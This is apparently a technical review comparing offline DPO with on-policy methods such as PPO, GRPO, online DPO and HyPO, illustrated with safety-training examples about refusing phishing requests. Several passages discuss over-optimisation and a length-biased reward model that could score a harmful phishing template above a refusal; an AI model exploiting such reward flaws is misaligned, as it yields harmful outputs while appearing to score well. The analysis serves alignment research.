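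Wu and colleagues later proved that passive sampling, which uses the current best estimate with no exploration bonus, is efficient in the long run. Their guarantee includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ can still make learning extremely slow, which is consistent with Proposition 2.1. In their simulations with six possible responses, adding a bonus made only a slight difference.

Kim and colleagues explain why plain on-policy DPO often beats offline DPO without any bonus. Once the first batch has taught the policy something, its next batch contains more of the responses that matter, so each round of labels is more informative than the last. Let $C$ measure how poorly the initial policy covers the target, $R$ how far away the target may be, and $\varepsilon$ the error that one is willing to accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of samples needed is

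$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With $C$ at 10,000, $R$ at 5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, that is a million samples against about 39,000. Both methods still need roughly $C$ samples to get started. The proof assumes a simplified class of policies and a labeller whose preferences exactly follow the true reward. But both methods are versions of DPO, so the advantage comes from where the responses originate, not from the loss or a separate reward model. This is the theoretical result that most directly supports the exploration argument.

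### What does exploration need to find in safety training?

None of these theorems is about safety, so their implications for it have to be inferred. Training on mathematics often has to discover correct solutions that the model rarely produces, whereas safety training usually starts from a model that can already refuse. For a plainly harmful request, a refusal is likely to be among the model's common responses, and training only has to make it more common. As Kang points out, KL-regularised training reweights responses that the starting model already supports. The failure in Proposition 2.1 should therefore be unusual for such requests.

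DPO's fixed dataset is more likely than fresh samples to lack the harmful answers that the model being trained gives. Suppose the stored pairs, written by another model, contrast clean refusals with complete phishing emails. The model being trained might instead open with a refusal and then supply a fill-in template "for staff training", which no pair covers. Ordinary sampling from the model should be good at finding that answer, because it appears in the samples as often as the model gives it. If the model writes the template one time in ten, about a third of GRPO groups of four will contain it.

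Rare failures are harder to find by sampling. An answer that the model gives once in 10,000 samples appears in only 0.6 per cent of groups of 64 samples, but it would appear about a hundred times in a million such requests from users.

Adversarial prompts can reverse the situation. If the model refuses such a prompt only once in a thousand attempts, about 94 per cent of groups of 64 responses will contain no refusal, and Proposition 2.1 becomes relevant again. Stored data then have an advantage, since a preference pair can supply the refusal that the policy hardly ever writes. Consistent with this, *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fixed preference dataset can reduce the online exploration needed. Sampling responses does not discover new prompts, so an attack missing from the training set goes untested whichever method developers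 use.

Sampling the template during PPO helps only if the reward model gives it a low score. A reward model trained on clean refusals and complete emails may give a high score to an answer that begins with an apology, and PPO would then make the template more common.

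## If the reward model comes from the same preference pairs, what can sampling add?

When PPO trains a program to play an Atari game, the game gives every attempt a true score. For a language model, PPO usually relies on a reward model's estimate instead. That reward model is fitted to the same preference pairs that DPO would use directly, and no labeller reads the policy's new answers.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, state the puzzle in terms of information theory. By the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about where the data came from but can't add any. Fitting a reward model is processing, and so is scoring samples with it. They also prove that under ideal conditions the detour changes nothing. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward, the policy class contains the optimum,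 and training finds the exact optimum at every stage, then the two routes end at the same policy, however few pairs there are and however badly they cover the possible responses. (The coverage theorems of Song and colleagues escape this result because they bound the explicit reward and leave the implicit one unbounded.)

In experiments, methods that sample still usually perform better, so some ideal condition must not hold in practice. An obvious candidate explanation is that the reward model can score any response, including ones far from the stored pairs. It extrapolates those scores from old labels, and sampling determines which of them the policy learns from.

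### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five explanations. They used one loss throughout, IPO, a close relative of DPO:

$$\Big(\beta\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_c)-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big]-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, this loss is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios is 5, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The offline runs used responses from a stored dataset, while the online runs sampled both responses from the current policy.

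Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preference pairs to act as the judge, had it relabel those pairs, and treated its verdicts as the truth. They then trained two 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss. The offline policy trained on the relabelled pairs. The online policy trained on its own samples, with winners picked by a 770-million-parameter preference model fitted to the relabelled pairs. The two setups therefore differed in both the source of the responses and the labeller. The offline policy had the better labels, since they came directly from the judge, while the online policy's labels came from a smaller model's imitation of it.

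Both kinds of training *over-optimised*, meaning that beyond some point, further gains on the training signal made the policy worse as scored by the judge. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured each policy's win rate against a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts. For offline training they searched widely over learning rates, $\beta$ and training length, while for online training they used a single setting. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was large for OpenAI's summarisation data and Anthropic's helpfulness data, but smaller for Anthropic's harmlessness data and for comparisons from Chat Arena, a public site where users vote between chatbots.

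Online training covers many more kinds of response than offline training. To test whether this coverage was enough to explain the advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated, with its labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Using them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chat Arena data, where it came much closer to the online result. The shuffled and online runs had the same responses and labels, and differed only in when each pair was used. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date but not very.

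**Quality.** Tang and colleagues tested whether the stored responses were too poor by generating new pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and having the judge label them. A policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. In theory, offline IPO should improve on whatever policy generated its data, but the theory assumes that the data include every possible response, and a strong, narrow policy doesn't produce such data. Offline training went better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. Making the two responses more different did not help by itself.

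A DPO or IPO policy can also serve as a reward model and classify preference pairs. The separate preference models were better at this, with about 70 to 90 per cent accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70 per cent. But among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Online policies ranked the stored pairs correctly less than half the time and still wrote better responses, so learning to rank two given texts is evidently a poor substitute for learning to write a good one.

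**Loss and size.** When plain imitation of the winning response replaced IPO, a gap remained on two of three datasets, with Chat Arena again the exception. In that version, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap when the loss doesn't push any response down. The gap also remained with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, although it narrowed slowly as policy size increased.

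These experiments used older T5 models, and a simulated judge scored their responses to training prompts. A win on the harmlessness data means only that the judge preferred the response, so the win rate is not an attack success rate.

### Pushing bad responses down

Besides sampling, PPO lowers the probability of some responses, as DPO does. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call any such reduction a *negative gradient* and separate its effect from that of sampling.

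| | Stored responses | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Only raises good responses | SFT on the chosen responses | Imitating the best of the policy's samples |
| Also lowers bad responses | DPO, IPO | PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

Some of their tests used an artificial reward that depended only on length, so they could choose which lengths were best. In one task, shorter was always better, and the reference policy rarely wrote very short responses. PPO improved faster on this task when it drew smaller, fresher batches. In another, the best length was the average in the data, which the reference policy produced very often, and fresher batches made almost no difference. Freshness mattered most in a third task, where short responses were again best and made up most of the preference data but were still rare under the reference policy.

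The negative gradient also helped most when good responses were rare under the reference policy. DPO clearly beat running SFT on the chosen responses in that case, but only matched it when good responses were common. The benefits of sampling and the negative gradient also added up. On both short-response tasks, DPO on fresh samples labelled by a reward model beat both offline DPO, which has the same loss, and PPO, which also uses fresh samples. Fresher samples also gave better results with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences.

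Tajwar and colleagues attribute both benefits to speed. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy currently gives a response and $q$ the probability under the best policy. KL divergence is not symmetric: weighted imitation of stored responses minimises it from $q$ to $p$, and on-policy reinforcement learning minimises it from $p$ to $q$. If every response has its own free parameter, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of a response by the following amounts, apart from a constant shared by all responses:

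$$\text{imitation: } \eta\,(q-p)\qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \eta\,p\Big(\log\frac{q}{p}+D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

Suppose the policy refuses the phishing prompt half the time and writes the email otherwise, while the best policy refuses 99 per cent of the time. An imitation step raises the log-odds of a refusal by 0.98$\eta$, and an on-policy step raises them by 2.30$\eta$. The on-policy step is larger because it contains a logarithm that grows large for a response the best policy almost never gives.

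The on-policy step doesn't always have this advantage, because it is multiplied by $p$ and so has only a weak effect on responses the policy rarely writes. If the policy refuses one time in ten, the same formulas give 1.78$\eta$ for imitation and 1.22$\eta$ for the on-policy step. Tajwar and colleagues' theorem covers particular cases, such as two responses that are currently equally likely. Their result for the negative gradient is looser, and shows that with suitable rejected responses it widens the gap between good and bad responses at least as fast as imitation does.

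### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues found a gap even with the optimiser fixed, so speed can't be the full explanation. They trained Pythia models to summarise, using DPO in every run. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same preference pairs. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best against the worst. They call this online DPO, but they sample only once, from the initial policy, so it amounts to one round of iterative DPO.

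With the same settings and number of gradient steps, DPO on fresh samples beat offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. The lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate across different amounts of preference data. A further round from the finished offline DPO policy also improved it, with no new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts with fresh samples hardly changed the result, so they doubt that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. Better regularisation towards the reference policy didn't seem enough to explain the result either, since all the runs used the same regulariser. In another test, they replaced the varied human-labelled data with pairs sampled from the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. One round of fresh samples from that model now only matched offline DPO, while a round sampled from the DPO policy still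 brought a gain. In this test at least, having a reward model wasn't enough without samples from a policy trained beyond the SFT model.

Their preferred explanation is a *generation-verification gap*: for many tasks, judging a finished answer is simpler than producing a good one. A reward model only has to learn the judgement. DPO has to learn the policy directly, which means learning what each token is worth before the rest of the response exists. For a partial response $s$, that worth is

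$$V(s)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. Take a response that begins "I can't write that email", with a reward of 1 if the finished text is harmless and 0 if it contains a usable template, and $\beta$ at 0.5. Suppose that after a full stop the reference policy ends harmlessly 99 per cent of the time, but that after ", but" it supplies a template half the time. The full stop is then worth 0.996 and ", but" is worth 0.717. A reward model needs only to recognise the template. DPO's implicit reward has to get such values right at every token, and they depend on the habits of the reference policy as well as on the labellers' preferences.

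If this is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, an extra round of training on fresh samples added at most about 1 percentage point. In the other case, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Anyone who knows that summary well enough to judge the overlap can also write it out, and the extra round added nothing. Both results fit the explanation, but the ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence because a reward model that had failed to learn ROUGE-L would produce the same outcome.

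Other studies also find that separate reward models generalise better, but disagree about the reason. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than a separately trained one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found the same weakness when the data, loss and language model were held equal. Their evidence suggests that the implicit reward often generalises poorly to changes in wording because it is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. They reject the explanation that it struggles because the model has to generate as well as judge.

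### When a model can't represent the best answer

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express what they need to. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when they can't. A model class is *misspecified* if no setting of its weights gives the right answer. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the comparison between DPO and two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it, comes out as follows:

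| | Some policy in the class is optimal | No policy in the class is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Some reward model in the class is correct | Equal | Two-stage training is at least as good, and fresh samples may not help DPO catch up |
| No reward model in the class is correct | DPO is at least as good | Either can win; if the two classes match, DPO and two-stage training are equal and online DPO can beat both |

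Their example for the top right cell translates easily into safety training. Let $y_1$ be a refusal and $y_2$ a harmless explanation of how phishing works, each with reward 1. Let $y_3$ be a response that starts as a refusal and ends with a usable template, with reward 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time. The policy is too crude to treat $y_3$ as a thing of its own and represents it as halfway between the other two, so its probabilities must be proportional to

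$$e^{t},\quad e^{-t},\quad 1$$

for some number $t$. Raising $t$ ranks the refusal above the template, as the labels require, but ranks the explanation below it, which is wrong. Lowering $t$ has the opposite effect. The DPO loss is therefore lowest at $t=0$, and the policy goes on giving the template a third of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Two-stage training starts from a correct reward model and instead selects the available policy with the highest average reward minus the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that policy has a $t$ of about 10 or −10. It gives the refusal nearly always or the explanation nearly always, and gives the template less than once in 20,000 responses. It gets some comparisons wrong because it ranks the other good response below the template, but it hardly ever writes either.

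Fresh samples don't help DPO here. At $t=0$ the policy produces the three responses equally often, so new pairs repeat the comparisons that the loss already balances. Shi and colleagues prove that even a sampler designed to bring online DPO close to the true objective can fail to eliminate such a gap. The advantage over DPO comes from optimising average reward directly, with a reward model that can distinguish $y_3$ from the other two.

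With limited data, a second difference appears even when both classes contain the right answer. Suppose a response has $d$ features and only $k$ of them affect its reward. In a simplified task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues show that a reward model can learn from $n$ pairs with an error of around $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the two rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. Much as in Swamy's explanation, this happens because token values mix the simple reward with the behaviour of the reference policy, so they are no longer simple.

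Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments on safety data with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the ground truth and compared two-stage training with online DPO, both of which sample from the policy. Two-stage training did better with a perfect reward model and the lower half of the policy frozen, but online DPO did better with a weakened reward model and a fully trainable policy. In a separate experiment, they trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for which response was safer. With fewer pairs, the reward models ranked responses better than the DPO policies did.

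### Where the explanations conflict

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is itself important. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how sampling helps, because the labels on the new samples come from the old data. But their own account doesn't easily explain the result of the shuffling test. Both runs in that test learned from the same responses, labelled by the same preference model, so any benefit of first learning a simple judgement was available to both, yet the shuffled run still did worse than the other on most of the data.

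One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that the reward model extrapolates from the old labels better than DPO's implicit reward does, and that fresh samples apply its scores to responses the policy is currently likely to write, where a gradient step can use them. Tripling the number of prompts, as Swamy and colleagues did, doesn't test this, because the additional samples came from the same starting policy and went out of date just as quickly. This explanation also fits the failure of Tang's high-quality data, which lay too far from the SFT model.

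Shi's results limit both explanations. If the policy can't represent the best behaviour, sampling may add nothing to DPO. If the reward model is the weak part, a method that relies on it can do worse than DPO. So neither on-policy training nor a separate reward model is better in all of these cases.

### What could apply to refusals?

For a plainly harmful request, most of these explanations predict a small benefit from sampling. A short refusal is about as easy to write as to recognise, so it is more like a two-word summary than a full one. Refusals are also usually common to begin with, like the average-length responses in Tajwar's second task. Tang's harmlessness data fit this prediction, with a smaller peak difference and generally fewer training steps needed to learn the dataset. This is weak evidence, because the Chat Arena data also showed a smaller difference and aren't specifically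 about refusals.

The prediction changes for requests that call for a careful partial answer, such as the office manager's question about what phishing emails look like. A good response is longer, and a single sentence can turn it into a usable phishing template. Judging the finished text is then much easier than planning it token by token, so combining a reward model with fresh samples should help more. A policy might also blur safe and unsafe answers together on these requests, as in Shi's example, though modern language models are far less crude than the one in the proof.

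The choice between Swamy's explanation and Razin's would matter most for adversarial prompts. If reward models do better only because judging is easier than writing, they should have little advantage when the right response is a one-line refusal, however the attacker words the request. But if implicit rewards fail because they depend on particular tokens, a reworded attack could expose that weakness even when the right response is that short. None of these experiments measured attack success rates on reworded prompts, so they don't show which prediction holds.

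## How much of the gap closes when DPO is given fresh samples?

If stale responses are holding DPO back, replacing them during training should help even when the loss stays the same. Let $s$ be the number of policy updates between refreshes of the sampling model, the copy of the policy that generates responses. Online DPO has $s=1$, offline DPO has $s=\infty$, and semi-online DPO lies in between.

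Researchers had tried methods at different points in this range before anyone compared them closely. Iterative DPO trains on a whole dataset and then has the new model write responses for the next round, so its $s$ is large. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described an early fully online version, in which another language model, rather than a person, compared the policy's fresh responses.

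### From offline to online in steps

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$ directly. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models for mathematics and for following instructions.

For mathematics, an automatic checker gave each response a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To make a DPO pair, the researchers picked a correct response at random as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. They skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. For instruction following, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. GRPO used the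 same kinds of reward directly.

Offline DPO also used these reward signals, on responses that the starting model had written. Its training data therefore matched the model more closely than DPO data often does in practice, where the pairs may come from other models.

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
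| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

GPT-4 judged the win rates, with an adjustment for its tendency to prefer longer responses.

Offline DPO achieved 56 per cent of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and 46 per cent on AlpacaEval. Semi-online DPO recovered most or all of the rest. On AlpacaEval, refreshing the sampling model every 10 updates closed 95 per cent of the gap between offline and online DPO. The standard errors on Math500, between 1.1 and 1.6 points, are too large to rank the methods that use fresh samples, but all of them clearly beat offline DPO. The pattern was the same on two other mathematics benchmarks.

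GRPO had no advantage over DPO once DPO had fresh samples, and it scored about 8 points lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval. That difference is well outside the standard errors, but these reflect only uncertainty in scoring the finished models, not variation between training runs.

### What else changed between the runs?

The instruction-following runs isolate the effect of the refresh rate fairly well, because all the DPO runs had the same loss, $\beta$, learning rate and reward model, and the reference policy stayed fixed. This design also removes a difference present in Tang's experiments, where the offline and online policies learned from different labellers.

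The mathematics runs isolate the effect of fresh samples less well, because Lanchantin and colleagues also refreshed the reference policy in semi-online and online DPO but kept it fixed in offline DPO. Refreshing the reference policy lets the model move further from its starting point, since the loss then measures movement from a recent version. Some of the improvement on Math500 could come from this. They refreshed it because online DPO with a fixed reference policy sometimes collapsed into very short responses. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, so the preference pairs favoured short responses.

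DPO and GRPO differed in more than the form of the loss. The KL coefficient was 0.001 for GRPO but 0.1 or 0.01 for DPO, and GRPO learned from every response in a group while DPO used only two. The number of responses probably mattered little, because performance hardly changed when the researchers averaged the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct response with an incorrect one.

The safe interval between sample refreshes depends on the task. Refreshing every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but made instruction-following training unstable with the settings used. Those settings had 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so the model had already seen every prompt after about 32 updates.

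Fresh samples also seem to have avoided a common side effect of offline DPO, in which the chosen responses become less probable. Some developers counter this by adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues found that such a term didn't help semi-online or online DPO on mathematics, and explained that the probability had not fallen much without it.

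Fresh samples can change which policy DPO converges to, as well as how fast it converges. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the policy can represent any distribution, one policy fits every pair, however often each pair appears. Otherwise, DPO trades off how well the policy fits different pairs, and more frequent pairs count for more. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique best policy when the sampler and the reference policy both give every response some probability, and analyses how that policy depends on the sampler.

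The AlpacaEval gains should also be read with caution. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and responses grew longer during semi-online and online training, so the researchers adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this loss and gave 57.3 per cent, but only because the second reward covered mathematics, which the first did not.

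None of the runs measured attack success rates or over-refusal. A mathematics checker is rarely wrong about an answer, but a reward model for safety can easily score one incorrectly. If the reward model favours length, it might score a long answer containing a phishing template above a one-line refusal, and fresh samples would then give the policy more chances to learn to produce harmful answers.

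### Fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues designed HyPO, which penalises KL divergence on unlabelled fresh samples, to give DPO the bound on KL divergence that online reinforcement learning has in their theory. Imposing that bound as a constraint, and then turning the constraint into a penalty, gives

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

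where developers choose $\lambda$ by experiment. At each step the training code computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, samples responses from the current policy, and estimates the gradient of the KL divergence from them:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

HyPO's penalty pushes a sampled response down in proportion to its log-ratio. Suppose offline training has accidentally raised the phishing text message from one response in 1,000 to one in 10. Its log-ratio is then log 100, or 4.6, so the penalty pushes it down hard even though no labeller has ever seen it. If the reference policy already wrote that message one time in 10, the log-ratio is zero and the penalty doesn't push it down at all. The penalty would also push down a new and better refusal just as hard as a new scam. HyPO can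 therefore limit accidental drift, but it can't find and remove harmful answers that the model gave from the start.

In 2024, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. With 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 per cent, as judged by GPT-4, against 44.4 per cent for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was also lower, at 49 against 69, so greater divergence can't explain the gain. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rates were 46.4 and 42.2 per cent, but this difference is less certain because each rate varied by about 2.5 points between random seeds.

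HyPO also beat DPO when the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained on general chat data, with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7% compared with 28.4%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the fresh samples mostly prevented a decline. DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it at 8.09.

HyPO and DPO use the same preference pairs and neither has a separate reward model, so these results suggest that some of the benefit of sampling doesn't depend on judging the new responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still has a higher win rate on TL;DR, so this isn't the whole benefit, though PPO also adds a reward model and changes the loss.

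### GRPO as a comparison of pairs

The close results for online DPO and GRPO are less surprising in light of an algebraic likeness between them. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, analysed GRPO with rewards of only 0 and 1. Take a group of $G$ responses, of which $m$ succeed and $n$ fail, and let $p=m/G$. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

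$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Let $g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ be the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. Leaving out the clip, the KL penalty and the division by response length, GRPO's update direction is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,g_i=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big)=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{mn}\sum_{j\,\text{succeeds}}\;\sum_{k\,\text{fails}}(g_j-g_k)$$

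where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the averages over the successes and the failures. GRPO thus compares every success with every failure. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derive much the same result.

With two responses, one refusal and one phishing email, the sums contain a single pair:

$$\text{GRPO: }\;\tfrac12\,(g_{\text{refusal}}-g_{\text{email}})\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\;\beta w\,(g_{\text{refusal}}-g_{\text{email}})$$

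Here $w$ is the weight from DPO's gradient. For this pair, the two methods' gradients have the same direction and differ only in magnitude.

Wu, Ma and colleagues argue that GRPO works because it contrasts responses to the same prompt, and that estimating the average reward accurately matters less. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are similar, so their gradients tend to be correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes some of the shared noise. If the correlation is $\rho$, the best-scaled subtraction leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, which is 36 per cent when $\rho$ is 0.8.

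To test this, they trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using groups of 2 and 16 responses. Each batch contained 512 responses, from 256 prompts for groups of 2 and 32 prompts for groups of 16. Groups of 2 retained 98.1 per cent of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the responses and about a fifth of the training time.

That percentage includes ability the models had before training. On MATH-500, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.1 to 74.4 per cent with groups of 2 and to 76.0 with groups of 16, so the smaller groups delivered 85 per cent of the gain. With groups of 2, the same model solved 46.8 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.4 per cent with groups of 16. The main experiments compare GRPO at different group sizes, so they support the claim that pairs are enough for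 GRPO, but they don't show that DPO would do equally well.

### Where the likeness ends

The algebra compares the two methods' updates on the same pair, but in practice they rarely train on the same pairs, because offline DPO reuses stored pairs while GRPO compares only responses the policy has just generated.

The weights also change differently. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a fourfold rise in the odds of the refusal against the email lowers DPO's weight only from 0.5 to 0.47, so early in training the two updates are almost proportional. After a million-fold rise the weight is 0.2. GRPO's coefficient for a mixed pair stays at ½ however far the policy moves, but mixed pairs become rare. When a policy refuses half the time, half of its groups of two are mixed, but when it refuses 99 per cent of the time, only one in 50 is. DPO's weight also depends on the reference policy, which affects GRPO only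 through the KL penalty.

Group size should matter most for safety when failures are rare. One harmful answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of −3.87, compared with −1 in a group of two, so the larger group discourages it more strongly. Group size also matters when successes are rare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two mainly for prompts on which the model succeeds 30 to 70 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 5 per cent, only about 10 per cent of groups of two contain both a success and a failure, compared with 56 per cent of groups of 16.

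Wu, Ma and colleagues reply that eight groups of two contain as many responses as one group of 16 and are at least as likely to include a success, provided that the policy doesn't get worse between groups. This holds when the total number of samples is equal, but in their own experiments the groups of two had only an eighth as many samples in total.

Other results on group size are mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that models learned the most from a given number of distinct training examples with groups of 32, though smaller groups were better when computing power was limited. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, GRPO reached 55.7 per cent on Math500 with groups of 4, 58.1 with groups of 8 and 57.6 with groups of 12.

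Safety rewards are often graded scores, which also affects how DPO compares with GRPO. When GRPO uses groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. Two good refusals scoring 0.90 and 0.89 then produce as strong an update as a refusal scoring 1 and a phishing email scoring 0. DPO has a similar problem when it labels the higher-scoring response as chosen and discards the scores. GRPO without that division, the version Lanchantin and colleagues used, keeps the size of the difference between rewards.

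They kept GRPO fully on-policy because PPO's justification for reusing old samples relies on an advantage for each token, and GRPO has only one for the whole response. Yao and colleagues argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that a simple relative of GRPO can learn from off-policy data if developers regularise the updates and deliberately shape the data. The question of how far $s$ can rise before training suffers therefore applies to GRPO as well as DPO.

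### A conflicting result from models that reason first

Bhaskar and colleagues found a large gap between DPO and both PPO and GRPO, even though the policy generated the responses in the DPO pairs and all three methods used the same reward model. Their models generated a plan before each response. Each score below is an average over three chat benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100.

| Starting model, with reasoning | Before preference training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
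|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Reasoning doesn't seem to cause the gap, because DPO still trailed when the Llama model answered directly. It scored 26.1, compared with 37.4 for PPO and 35.8 for GRPO. The order was different for the base Qwen model trained with reasoning but without any SFT. There, GRPO scored 29.0, DPO 3.7 and PPO −19.4, barely above the untrained model's −20.8.

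How often the pairs were refreshed may explain the conflict with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues. Pairs "sampled from the policy" could be new at every update or come from one batch written before training. Bhaskar and colleagues call their method on-policy DPO, but their appendix describes DPO as offline. If the policy wrote the pairs only once, their DPO corresponds to the offline runs in the earlier table, and the gaps are fairly similar in size. On AlpacaEval 2, their DPO achieved 44 per cent of GRPO's improvement for the Llama model with reasoning, and Lanchantin's offline DPO achieved 54 per cent. If the pairs were fresh throughout, the loss or its settings must account for much more of the difference between DPO and GRPO than Lanchantin's experiments suggest.

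## Which method gives the safer model in direct comparisons?

PPO's clearest safety win over DPO came in 2024, when Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with both methods. When they changed DPO's training data, the safety gap almost disappeared, but a helpfulness gap remained. In newer comparisons, the differences between methods are usually smaller, and the choice of preference pairs and labels often matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

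### PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They trained this model with DPO on responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, which it had not written, and separately with PPO on its own responses, scored by a reward model. They evaluated the resulting models with two scoring models from SafeRLHF's creators, one for harm and one for helpfulness, neither of which was used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released by the same creators.

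| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT on Alpaca) | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 99.6 | +4.47 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh samples, 1 round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
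| DPO on fresh samples, 2 rounds | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| DPO on fresh samples, 4 rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |

The first change was extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO. The resulting model was both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO, so the stored responses were closer to what the model would write itself. The safety rate rose by 16.4 points. Some of that gain may come from the SFT alone, since imitating safe answers is also safety training.

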